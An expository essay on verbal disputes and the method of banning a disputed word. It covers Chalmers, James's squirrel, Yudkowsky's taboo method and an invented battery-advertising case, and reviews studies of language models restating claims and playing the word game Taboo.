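# Checking whether a restatement without the disputed word keeps each side's meaning

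## Disputes about words and the method of banning the disputed word

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that arises wholly because the two sides differ over what a word means. An old test for one is to ban the word, have each side restate its claim without it, and see what, if anything, they still disagree about. A language model can now write these restatements, even for people who are absent, which raises the question of whether each restatement still makes the person's original claim.

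The best-known example comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing fiercely about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk, and a man on the other side hurries round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. Nobody disputed how the man or the squirrel moved, but the campers were evenly split on whether the man goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote. He told them that it depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and then north again, the man goes round it. If they meant being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time.

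Most of the party seemed content with this. One or two of the "hotter disputants", as James calls them, thought it a shuffling evasion and made the serious complaint that they had meant plain honest English "round".

### What makes a dispute verbal

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence S verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression T in S means, and that disagreement fully explains their dispute over S. It is not enough for the disagreement about T to cause the dispute. A quarrel about a word might turn two people into enemies who then quarrel about everything else, but the later quarrels would not be verbal. A rough test is whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed about T, though Chalmers warns that this test has counterexamples.

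A substantive dispute remains even when the parties agree about what the words mean. In a revised version of the paper, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers gives the example of whether a meteor caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, which clarifying the vocabulary will not settle. A dispute can also be partly verbal. In that case, one party takes a sentence S to mean p and the other takes it to mean q, but they also disagree about p, q, or both.

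Whether a dispute is verbal or substantive depends on the parties and what they already agree on, not just on the sentence they are arguing over. Suppose two people agree that the man goes round some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse. They too can argue over "the man goes round the squirrel", but their dispute is substantive.

Chalmers considers two simpler definitions and finds both too narrow. Under one, we would replace the disputed word with each party's definition and check whether the parties agree about the resulting sentences. But many words have no clear definition, even for people who use them well. In *Moby Dick*, for example, Ishmael disagrees with Linnaeus and insists that the whale is a fish. The two could agree on every fact about whales, including that they have lungs and warm blood, without either being able to define "fish".

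The other definition requires that S express a different proposition for each party. This fails because people can be wrong about what their own words mean. Suppose that A and B agree that Sue said something false without believing it to be false. B says that she lied, thinking that "lie" covers any false statement, but takes it back after some reflection. Both may have had the same concept of lying all along, so S may have expressed the same proposition for both, even though their dispute was plainly about a word. This matters for restating another person's view, because that person may have no definition to offer, or may offer one that they would soon withdraw.

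A verbal dispute can still matter. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and people treat an act differently if they call it "torture". Chalmers calls a verbal dispute pointless only when how people use the word makes no difference to anything the parties care about.

### The method of elimination

Since definitions are so hard to come by, Chalmers wants a method that does not start from them. His method of elimination has three steps:

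1. Ban the disputed word T.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree. The disagreement must itself be nonverbal, and it must be part of the original dispute, though the new sentence need not be a paraphrase of the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was, unless the ban has left the language without the means to state the issue at all.

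In the argument over whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, the parties can still disagree about whether others helped him in his plan to kill Kennedy after "alone" is banned. That is a residual dispute, a disagreement that they can state without the word, and it is about what happened in the world. In the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that the two sides still disagree about once "planet" is banned.

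Chalmers would ask both sides of a dispute over a term T, "can you state what you are disagreeing about without using (or mentioning) T?" The words "or mentioning" rule out the answer that the word "planet" ought to cover Pluto, which would only repeat the verbal dispute. He offers the method as a source of evidence, not a mechanical procedure, so the person applying it still has to recognise when a dispute is substantive.

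Often one ban is not enough. A compatibilist holds that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything people do, and an incompatibilist denies it. With "free will" banned, they may find that they disagree about whether determinism leaves room for moral responsibility. That disagreement looks substantive, but they may also mean different things by "moral responsibility", so one can ban that phrase too and look again. Or they may find they agree that determinism is compatible with a certain degree of responsibility but rules out a higher degree that would justify retributive punishment. In that case they differed only over how much responsibility "free will" requires. To save rounds, Chalmers suggests banning undisputed cognates and synonyms along with the disputed word, which together make up a ban list. The parties sometimes disagree about which words are synonyms, so they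 may also dispute what belongs on the list.

Chalmers has a special version of the method for arguments over questions of the form "What is X?", which he calls the subscript gambit. For example, one party may say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability "freedom₁" and the second "freedom₂". They then check whether they disagree about either of them. They might, for instance, disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂ or whether freedom₁ is enough. If they agree about what each ability is worth and what kind of responsibility goes with it, their dispute was only about the word.

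James's more heated disputants would object that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom, or really going round. Chalmers answers that they may disagree about which sense fits their community's usage, and that linguists or psychologists can investigate this. But someone who knows that the man goes round₁ the squirrel but not round₂ it already knows everything important about the man and the squirrel. Some philosophers reply that "is this going round?" is a question about the world like any other, worth getting right for its own sake. Chalmers thinks any remaining interest in the question is an interest in language. That seems right in the squirrel case. It seems less convincing when a statute or contract contains the word, but he has already set those cases apart.

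The popular form of the method comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after the Hasbro party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In the post's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it does not. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree generates acoustic vibrations, Barry says that it generates no auditory experiences, and they no longer disagree. If "acoustic vibrations" causes trouble, they can ban that as well and talk about pressure waves in a material medium. Yudkowsky also points out that a shared word can hide a real disagreement. A room of futurists may all agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, but turn out to disagree when they have to describe what they expect to see without using the term.

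His bans are stricter than Chalmers's. For free will he would also ban "choose", "decide" and "responsible" from the start, so the compatibilist could not fall back on moral responsibility. He also warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one. This warning seems to rule out the subscript gambit, but a subscripted word is only shorthand for a definition the parties have already stated, so anyone can replace it with that definition.

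### Ana, Ben and the battery

The example used from here on is invented. A firm advertised ten hours of battery life. The figure came from a test with a dimmed screen, and buyers get about six hours. Ana says the firm lied, meaning it said something it knew would leave buyers with a false belief. Ben says it did not lie, meaning it said nothing it believed was false. He also doubts the firm knew its figure would mislead buyers.

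Suppose Ana and Ben can't use "lie", "lying", "liar" or the obvious synonyms. Ben says that the firm didn't say anything it believed false, and nothing in Ana's charge commits her to denying this. Ana says the firm knew that the figure would leave buyers with a false belief, and Ben doubts it. This second disagreement remains without the word, so the dispute is partly verbal and partly about what people at the firm knew, which internal emails might settle. Ana says that the firm lied in her sense (lied₁), Ben says that it did not lie in his (lied₂), and they disagree about whether it lied₁.

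Settling the residual dispute would settle the original one only if the answer went one way. If the emails showed that nobody at the firm had any idea, Ana would have to drop her charge, and both would say that the firm did not lie. If they showed that the firm knew, Ben would still say that it did not lie, because he uses the word without regard to what buyers end up believing. Ana and Ben would then disagree only about the word. This makes it harder to decide whether the residual dispute is "part of" the original.

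### When a model writes the restatements

In Chalmers's version, the parties restate their own claims when he puts the question to them. Albert and Barry also impose the ban on themselves. People can restate their own views badly, and the case of Sue shows that they can misunderstand their own words, but they don't risk being misread by someone else at that step. A language model that writes the restatements for them can misread their claims. If it drops "knew" from Ana's claim, for example, Ben has nothing left to doubt.

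Researchers already use models for similar work. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used an ensemble of models to extract the premises behind opinions on AI risk from interviews with guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and then compared guests with opposing views, including pairs who had never spoken to each other. The guests took no part in the analysis and the researchers banned no words, but the results give an idea of how much a third party has to fill in. For 76.0% of the 1,943 conclusions, the argument included at least one premise that the speaker had never stated. Among the definitional premises, 39.7% were unstated, and a restatement without the disputed word would have to spell these out. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of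 thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that clarification in a live exchange might have removed some of the differences they found.

When a definition is missing, a model will often fill in the word's usual meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave models multiple-choice questions about words that a document defines in its own way, and withheld the definition. In their tests with made-up vocabularies, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, against 4.2% for words that kept their ordinary meaning. The same model could apply unusual definitions when it had them, following them on 99.8% of items in a separate test that stated them in the prompt. Asking a model to work out the meaning itself helped little. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 70% to 97% correct with the source's definition, but only to 71% with an explanation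 it wrote from its own prior knowledge.

Answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from restating a person's view. Models also drafted most of the questions and answer keys, and the documents had written definitions that could be withheld, while a party to an argument usually has none. Still, the direction of the error is a concern for Ana. A model given only her sentence "the firm lied" may well return the most familiar sense of the word, that the firm said something it believed false, which is Ben's sense. That would be a substituted reading, one the restater supplied in place of the party's own.

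Giving a restating model more of the conversation helps only if the conversation contains the speaker's meaning. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older codebase in Lua-Torch. Chalmers would call this a merely verbal agreement. Liu and colleagues planted disagreements of this sort in synthetic dialogues and asked nine models to list them. The best F1 score, which combines the share of listed disagreements that were real with the share of real ones the model found, was 33.8%. The models did better when they wrote multiple-choice questions for the participants, who were played by another model given their private background, and the best score rose to 49.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to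 private context that never came up in the dialogue. Newer models may interpret a transcript better, but a restating model that has only the transcript still has to guess which Torch the lead meant, because he never said.

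## Deciding what a restatement has to preserve

To tell whether a model has misread Ana, we first have to decide what a correct restatement of her claim would keep. That depends on what the sentence is for. A restatement of one party's claim replaces the claim, so it should mean the same thing. A sentence that expresses the residual dispute only has to state a disagreement that was part of the original one. It need not be a paraphrase, and Chalmers considers it enough to capture some aspect of the dispute.

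One of his examples is an argument over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. With "murderer" banned, the parties may still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. That is a good residual dispute, but nobody who calls Simpson a murderer means that he used a knife, so the claim about the knife would be a bad restatement.

Confusing the two standards leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who expects the residual sentence to be a paraphrase will throw out the knife and may conclude that nothing is left to disagree about. Someone who accepts any restatement that captures "some aspect" of a claim might take "the figure left buyers with a false belief" as Ana's charge, though it leaves out the one thing Ben doubts.

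### When one dispute is part of another

Chalmers first suggests that a dispute over a new sentence S′ is part of the dispute over S when the parties disagree about S partly in virtue of disagreeing about S′. This assumes that some disputes are more fundamental than others, which is controversial, so he also gives a counterfactual test that is easier to apply. It has two conditions:

- reasonable parties who came to accept S′ as true would then both accept S as well;
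- reasonable parties who came to reject S′ as false would then both reject S as well.

Let S be "the firm lied" and S′ be "the firm knew that its figure would leave buyers with a false belief". Agreeing that S′ is false would end the argument, but agreeing that it is true would not, because of how Ben uses "lied". So S′ fails the condition about truth, and on a strict reading the dispute about what the firm knew is not part of the dispute about whether it lied.

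This looks like a fault in the test, because the dispute is partly verbal by Chalmers's own definition and so should have a substantive part. When he introduces subscripted words, he also uses a weaker condition, that resolving the new disagreement would "at least partly" resolve the old one. That condition fits the battery case better. S′ can count as part of the dispute if settling it in at least one direction would end the argument over S, as long as someone records which direction.

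The test can also be too easy to pass. People arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might disagree about whether traditions deserve respect or, if they both treat the astronomical society's president as the authority on the word, about who the president is. Settling either question could settle whether they call Pluto a planet, but only by settling what "planet" means. Chalmers calls such a link metalinguistically mediated and excludes it by stipulation. If Ana and Ben agreed to follow whichever dictionary is more reliable, a dispute about which one that is could meet both conditions without helping them learn anything about the firm.

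Some false positives remain after the exclusion. Suppose instead that Ben grants that the firm knew buyers would end up with a false belief, and Ana grants that the firm believed its own figure. They now differ only over the word. But they also disagree about whether the advertising staff had seen battery data from ordinary use. Ana thinks they had, and if they hadn't, she would no longer think that the firm knew. Ben thinks they hadn't, and if they had, he would conclude that the firm didn't believe its figure. Either answer would bring them to agree about "the firm lied", so the test classifies a wholly verbal dispute as partly substantive. Chalmers describes this case in abstract form and isn't troubled by it. It only arises when people disagree both about a fact and about what the fact is evidence for, and it does lead them to a related substantive question.

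### What sameness of meaning can require

The requirement that a restatement "means the same" is too loose to check. Suppose Ana said "I'm fairly sure the firm lied about the battery", and her restatement is "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief". Each sentence in the table differs from that restatement in one respect.

| Feature | A sentence that breaks it | What has changed |
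| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth conditions | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it should have known would leave buyers with a false belief." | This would be true of a firm that was merely careless. |
| What follows from the claim | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it thought would leave buyers with a false belief." | It no longer follows that buyers would be wrong. |
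| Strength and hedging | "The firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief." | Ana was only fairly sure. |
| Scope | "I'm fairly sure the firm says things about its products that it knows will leave buyers with false beliefs." | A charge about one figure has become a charge about the firm's habits. |
| Evaluative force | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief, as any advertiser would." | The reproach has turned into a shrug. |
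| Vagueness left open | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it knew would make most buyers expect at least nine hours." | Ana gave no number of buyers or hours. |

Truth conditions and consequences overlap, because sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances have the same consequences. Listing both is still useful, since people often find it easier to say what follows from a claim than to describe every circumstance in which it would be true. Those circumstances have to include ones that never arose. Chalmers points out that people who disagree about whether Simpson is a murderer, and so about whom the word applies to, can still agree about what it means. So a restatement can be faithful even if it applies to a different set of firms from the ones Ana calls liars, because she may have some of the facts wrong.

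Evaluative force is the hardest feature to settle. "Lied" is a reproach, and even the restatement above the table may have lost some of that reproach. Philosophers disagree about whether it belongs to the word's meaning. Charles Stevenson argued in 1938 that such words have a descriptive and an emotive component, and that many ordinary-looking arguments are attempts to change which description the emotion is attached to. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think he had an important insight, but they do not assume that emotive force is part of meaning.

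They also show that people can disagree about something neither has literally said. One speaker says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another says no, there are two. On a familiar (though contested) account of number words, the first sentence literally means "at least one" and the second "at least two", so both are true. The speakers disagree about whether there is *exactly* one, which they convey without literally saying it. A restatement that kept only literal content would lose that disagreement. When Ben says that the firm did not lie, he may likewise be conveying that it did nothing wrong, which Ana would certainly dispute.

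A model trying to be helpful can easily make a vague claim more precise than the speaker made it. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett include how to make a vague term precise among the things people negotiate when they seem to be arguing about facts. A model that adds "nine hours" to Ana's claim has chosen for her how to make her term precise.

### Standards that are too weak or too strict

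The logician Restall (2015), in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants*, has a precise way of showing why the standard matters. He treats the two parties as speakers of different languages and looks for translations of both into a shared one. Say that Ana asserts a sentence C and Ben denies it. Translations t_A and t_B resolve the dispute if, in the shared language, one can coherently assert Ana's translated sentence and deny Ben's:

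t_A(C) ⊬ t_B(C)

Here X ⊢ Y means that asserting X and denying Y is incoherent, and X ⊬ Y means that doing so is coherent. James's squirrel is a simple case of X ⊬ Y, since one can coherently assert that the man goes round₁ the squirrel and deny that he goes round₂ it.

Without further conditions, almost any disagreement can be resolved this way. We can put the two languages side by side, leave every sentence as it was, and label each one as Ana's or Ben's. We then stipulate that a combined position is incoherent only if Ana's part is incoherent by her rules or Ben's part is incoherent by his. Asserting Ana's C and denying Ben's C is then coherent as long as each party's view is coherent on its own. Restall calls this "the way of the undergraduate relativist".

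The drawback is that nothing either party says bears on what the other says. The combined language doesn't even have an "and" that can join their claims. Take a sentence A of Ana's and a sentence B of Ben's, both of which someone could coherently deny. Their conjunction would have to entail both. But no coherent sentence on Ana's side can entail B, and none on Ben's side can entail A, because the sides don't interact.

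A language model can do the same thing in ordinary prose by writing "By Ana's standards the firm was dishonest, and by Ben's it was honest." This removes the word "lied", and the two halves don't conflict. But they would be compatible whatever Ana and Ben believed, so their compatibility isn't evidence that the dispute was verbal. Both restatements should use a shared vocabulary that lets a third person accept or reject either one.

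Restall's remedy is to restrict what counts as an acceptable translation. One requirement is that each translation render a conjunction as a conjunction, meaning an expression for which asserting "A and B" rules out exactly what asserting A and B separately rules out. The parties' two words for "and" are then equivalent in the shared language, so no merely verbal dispute can arise from a difference between them. A similar argument applies to "not". If both translations preserve negation, and one party asserts "not A" while the other denies it, they must disagree about A. With extra conditions, he extends this to "there exists" and "possibly". He concludes that the more we require of a translation, the fewer translations there are, and the fewer ways to settle verbal disputes.

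A weak standard for what a restatement must preserve makes disputes look verbal, and a very strict one leaves no acceptable restatement to compare. If people choose the standard after reading the restatements, they can pick one that gives the verdict they want.

### Writing the standard down

For Ana's claim, a standard written before the model produces anything might look like this:

- **Claim:** "I'm fairly sure the firm lied about the battery."
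- **Must keep:** the firm knew, and did not merely suspect; buyers would be wrong; the charge concerns one figure; Ana is fairly sure.
- **Must leave open:** how many buyers, and how wrong they would be.
- **Reproach:** not required in the restatement. Record separately that Ana blames the firm.
- **Unknown:** whether Ana thinks the firm wanted to mislead anyone. Do not fill this in.
- **Vocabulary:** shared with Ben's restatement. "Know", "believe", "false" and "wrong" stay available to both.
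- **Residual sentence:** need not paraphrase the claim. Settling it in at least one direction must end the argument over "lied", other than by settling what "lied" means.

Another user might reasonably require a restatement to keep the reproach, for example in a dispute about a public apology. Listing requirements is circular, however, because whoever writes "the firm knew" under "must keep" has already started to restate Ana's claim without the disputed word, and can misread her just as a model can. Quoting Ana beside each requirement reduces this risk. If there is nothing to quote, the entry belongs under "unknown".

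### Claims that resist restatement

Even the best restater cannot meet a strict standard for some claims. Ishmael has no definition of "fish", so nobody can write a phrase that matches his use of the word in every case. Restating the single claim "the whale is a fish" doesn't require such a phrase. Chalmers suggests that Ishmael and Linnaeus might agree that whales resemble typical fish in their superficial qualities and resemble mammals in the respects that matter to science. "The whale is like cod and herring in the ways a sailor notices" may be good enough for this dispute, if it is marked as approximate. Even if that fails, each party can learn the other's term, as Restall observes, without an explanation in words they already share. Linnaeus could pick up "fish₁" from Ishmael's examples. This stretches the ban on the disputed word, since "fish₁" would then stand for a way of sorting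 animals rather than a stated definition.

Some speakers mean by a word whatever their community means by it, which philosophers call semantic deference. James's campers who insisted on plain English "round" may have been doing this. Chalmers imagines a squirrel dispute in which both sides defer and the community has only one meaning for "go round". Both sides then express the same proposition with the disputed sentence, and at least one of them is mistaken about what the phrase means. The mistaken party wouldn't recognise a restatement that spelled out the community's meaning, but one that spelled out what that party believes the phrase means would not, strictly, give what the party said.

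The party's belief about the word is the better choice for diagnosing a dispute, because it explains why they are arguing. The standard should say that the restatement follows that belief. One way to apply this, based on a proposal by the philosopher Eli Hirsch that Chalmers discusses, is to imagine a community where everyone talks as Ana does and work out what "the firm lied" would mean there. Chalmers finds this useful for deferential speakers, but it doesn't help with someone who has misunderstood their own concept, like the person who says that Sue lied and later takes it back. Some would object that a dispute with a single shared meaning isn't verbal at all. In the revised version of his paper, Chalmers offers to call such disputes "schmerbal" instead, since nothing of substance depends on the label.

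A ban can also leave people without enough words to express their disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and his extreme case is a language whose only predicate is "tall". A Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about whether an act is right face a milder version. If they can't say "right", they can still argue about whether people ought to do it. If they also lose "ought" and every other moral word, they may agree about everything they can still say. Chalmers thinks they have then reached a bedrock dispute, which is substantive rather than verbal and concerns a concept so basic that no simpler terms would clarify it. He takes a similar view of disputes about whether mice are conscious, where substitutes such as "mice have experiences" make little progress.

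In these cases the restater should stop banning words, allow one word from the family again, and not count the lack of a residual dispute as evidence either way. The parties run out of things to disagree about in both exhaustion and a wholly verbal dispute. Chalmers says that one has to tell the two apart on independent grounds, and that the appeal to bedrock is rarely available. If two people agree about everything else concerning an object but still argue over whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". Harder cases depend on one's philosophy. Chalmers treats consciousness as a bedrock concept, while Daniel Dennett argues that once we have settled questions about functions such as discrimination and verbal report, any further question about consciousness is empty. The written standard therefore needs to list the words that stay available, so that a party can object to the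 list.

A restatement seems unable to mean exactly what the original meant and also be informative. This is the paradox of analysis, and it applies to restatements of every kind. In a dispute, part of the answer is that Ben learns what Ana has been accusing the firm of, even though her restatement gives him no new information about the firm. Ana may learn something about her own meaning as well. Chalmers says his account works best if speakers have beliefs about what their words mean, and these beliefs can be tacit and hard to articulate. A restatement can put such a belief into words for the first time, so a party's surprise is not by itself a sign of error.

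Analysis sometimes goes further and improves a concept. Chalmers counts the analysis of a mathematical limit as substantive progress because it showed what sort of property could play the roles limits play in characterising continuous functions and derivatives. A model might similarly improve Ana's claim by adding that the firm stood to profit. The addition might make for a better theory of lying, but it isn't part of what Ana said.

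### Disputes about how to use the word

Sometimes one side wants other people to use the word in a particular way. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when the speakers use a word in competing ways and thereby argue about how best to use it. They start from a case described by the linguist Chris Barker. Feynman is standing in plain view at a party, and a visitor asks what counts as tall locally. Someone answers, "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height and learns only how people there use "tall".

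In a negotiation, the speakers push for a usage instead of reporting one. Oscar and Callie taste the same chili and agree about what it tastes like, but Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. According to Plunkett and Sundell, each says something true by their own threshold for "spicy" while pressing the other to adopt that threshold. The threshold matters because cooks who agree that a chili is spicy tend to stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell think something similar happens when people who know all about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories argue over whether he was an athlete.

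If Oscar and Callie can't use "spicy", they have nothing left to disagree about in how the chili tastes. "We should call this spicy" mentions the banned word, and Chalmers's exclusion of metalinguistically mediated links rules out a dispute that matters only because it settles how to use the word. By this method, their dispute therefore counts as wholly verbal. That may be correct by his definition, but the restatement omits their argument about seasoning. Using Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology", Chalmers says the Pluto dispute is best understood as a debate about whether "planet" should include Pluto, given the word's scientific and cultural roles. He calls such questions substantive, although they are not about Pluto itself.

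Ana and Ben could end up in the same position. If the emails showed that the firm knew, they would disagree only about the word "lied", but Ana might still want people to blame a misleading advertiser as severely as one that states falsehoods. Calling misleading advertising "lying" is one way to bring that about. Her restatement can't include this aim without going beyond her claim about the firm, so the standard needs a separate entry for what each party thinks should happen if others accept their use of the word. The parties can often say this without the word. Oscar and Callie can argue about whether to add more spice, and Ana and Ben can argue about whether misleading buyers deserves the same penalty as telling them something false.

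Philosophers disagree about how common these negotiations are. Plunkett and Sundell call them ubiquitous, though they don't insist on the analysis for any particular area of evaluative talk. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine evaluative dispute. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that the account implies that competent speakers are unaware, on a massive scale, of what they are saying. It also argues that speakers can convey claims about usage only when they know that they mean different things by the word. Ana and Ben may not know this, in which case a model that restates "the firm lied" as "people should call this lying" would attribute to Ana a claim she never made, as well as breaking the ban. The entry about usage should stay at "unknown" unless she has said something about the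 word, or about what ought to follow from applying it.

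## Checking that the banned word is really gone

The ban on the disputed word is the easiest part of the standard to check. Once someone has decided which words to ban, a program can do most of the checking.

### Building the ban list

The list includes the disputed word and its inflections ("lie", "lies", "lied" and "lying"), words formed from it, such as "liar", and its synonyms and cognates. Chalmers would include only the undisputed synonyms and cognates, and Ana and Ben might well disagree about which those are. Ana might say that "knowingly misleading people" means the same as "lying", and Ben might say that it means something else. Banning "mislead" as a synonym of "lie" would therefore take Ana's side.

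A more neutral test is whether Ana and Ben could agree on what the firm said, what it knew and what buyers came to believe, and still argue about whether the word applies. If they could, the word can bring the old argument into the restatement, so it should go on the list even if it isn't a synonym for the banned word.

| Words | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lie, lies, lied, lying, liar | Ban | These are the disputed word and its relatives. |
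| fib, mendacious, mendacity | Ban | Both parties would accept them as synonyms or near enough. |
| deceive, deceit, deceptive | Ban | Ana and Ben could agree on the facts and still argue about whether the firm deceived anyone. |
| honest, dishonest, dishonesty | Ban | The same argument could continue over whether the firm was honest. |
| mislead, misleading | Allow | Both use it for leaving someone with a false belief, knowingly or not. |
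| know, believe, false, wrong | Allow | They need these words to state what they disagree about. |

"Deceive" also usually suggests that the firm wanted buyers to be wrong, and the standard for Ana's claim lists whether it did as unknown. "Dishonest" is broader than "lie", since thieves and cheats are dishonest too, but in an argument about an advertisement it would mean much the same thing. Banning "dishonest" doesn't lose Ana's reproach, because the standard records that separately.

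"Mislead" is the hardest word to judge. It can stay for this pair because Ben already uses it when he doubts that the firm knew its figure would mislead buyers. If he treated "misleading" as an accusation in itself, the word would have to be replaced, perhaps with "leave buyers with a false belief."

Leaving a word off the list by mistake usually means another round of banning. Banning one word too many can be worse, because the parties may be unable to state their disagreement. For instance, without "know" or any equivalent, Ana couldn't say the one thing that Ben doubts. The list should be ready before the model writes anything, and both parties should be able to object to it.

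### Looking for the word

The first check is a string match, which searches the restatement for each word on the list. It should ignore capitalization and match whole words only, because a search for the letters "lie" would also flag "believe", which Ben needs. Even a whole-word search for "lies" will flag "the problem lies in the dimmed screen", so a person should look at each hit. The search should treat a phrase as a single entry, since a ban on "free will" that also banned "will" by itself would rule out most sentences about the future.

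The program should also search only the restatement, because models often introduce their answers. An introduction such as "Here is Ana's claim without the word 'lie'" would fail the check even if the restatement after it didn't contain the word.

The second check compares stems or lemmas. A stem is what remains of a word after a program cuts off common endings, and a lemma is the form a dictionary lists. With either method, a short list can cover forms that nobody thought to type in. But a lemma match on "lie" will miss "liar", which has its own dictionary entry, so derived words have to be listed separately.

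The third check needs a reader, who looks for any new word or phrase that stands in for the banned word. A careful list would include "deceitful", but no list is likely to include "the firm pulled a fast one" or "the firm did what Ana accuses it of". The last example mentions the banned word indirectly, and Chalmers bans mention as well as use. The reader can apply the test used to build the list, asking of each important word whether Ana and Ben could agree on the facts and still argue about that word. If they could, the word goes on the list for the next round.

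The reader should look for the word itself, not for traces of the idea behind it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models had to write stories without mentioning a secret word. They always left out the word, but its theme still showed, and other models could often detect it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports something similar inside the models. A concept was harder to recover from their internal representations after an instruction to suppress it than after a direct mention, but much easier than when the prompt had never raised it. Such traces matter when a model has to keep a secret, but a restatement is supposed to preserve the idea. Ana's restated claim should still remind people of lying, but they should be able to understand it without settling what "lying" means.

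### Models playing Taboo

The closest experiment to this task uses Taboo, the party game that gave Yudkowsky's method its name. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) took 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game. Each card has a target word, which one player describes for others to guess, and a list of words the description may not contain. Two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma-3-4b and gpt-oss-20b, described each target in at most 30 words. gpt-oss-20b did this both with and without a reasoning step before its answer.

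In the prompting method, the prompt listed the forbidden words and instructed the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. Token blocking restricted the output directly. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one version blocked every token that overlapped with the start of a forbidden stem or lemma before the model wrote anything. A less restrictive version checked each word once it was complete and made the model go back and choose again if the word was forbidden.

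Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's internal features, without telling it which words to avoid. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. For each forbidden word they found the feature that responded most strongly, averaged those features' directions into a vector d, and changed the model's activity h at each step to

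h′ = h + α‖h‖d

where α sets the strength of the push, away from the forbidden words.

A description complied if it did not contain a forbidden word, a word with the same stem or lemma, or the target word. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that complied.

| Method | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 34.0% | 34.0% | 24.7% |
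| Prompting | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Words blocked as they appear | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Steering of internal features | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Prompting worked well for Gemma, and for gpt-oss-20b when it could reason first. Gemma used an exact forbidden word in 2.6% of its descriptions and only a related form in another 4.6%, so an exact string match would have missed most of its violations. Similarly, 97.4% of people's spontaneous descriptions avoided the forbidden words themselves, but only 82.1% also avoided related forms.

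Token blocking left almost no forbidden words, and most of the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target, which the instructions had never told the models to avoid. But blocking tokens in advance also ruled out unrelated words. One card's list included the phrase "per la miseria", so the method treated "per" and "la" as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens for that card, including "larghezza" (width) because it begins with "la".

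### How much the descriptions still told people

Eight people tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions and got 38.1% right with token blocking, 31.0% with steering and 23.4% with prompting. The percentages for blocking and prompting fit 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the gap between them could be due to chance. When people wrote the descriptions, other people guessed the target from 85% of the deliberate written ones and 95% of the spontaneous ones.

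The models were poor at guessing the target word from a description. Candussio and colleagues checked whether the start of the word was among a model's ten most likely continuations after it read the description. On Gemma's descriptions, gpt-oss-20b's success rate was below 10% in every condition. Gemma's was 24.7% with no ban, 11.3% with prompting, 17.5% with tokens blocked in advance and 21.1% with steering. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid the word writes cautious descriptions with little information, while blocking pushes it towards less obvious but more precise wording.

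That explanation fits Gemma's descriptions, but the results for gpt-oss-20b are mixed. With Gemma guessing, prompting lowered the rate from 21.6% to 16.5% when gpt-oss-20b had reasoned first, and made little difference when it hadn't (17.5% without a ban, 18.6% with one). Without reasoning, blocking tokens in advance raised the rate to 24.2%, but 17.5% of those descriptions contained the target word, which presumably made guessing easier. Obeying a ban does seem to make descriptions less informative, but how much depends a lot on the model and on how the ban works.

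Some descriptions were fluent but wrong. People flagged 25 of 160 as inappropriate. Under steering, Gemma described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin, and under token blocking, it described semolina as a drop of salty liquid. gpt-oss-20b described a carpenter as "the art of transforming wood", which is the craft, not the person. A model could easily make a similar mistake with Ana's claim by turning her charge against one firm into a description of misleading advertising in general.

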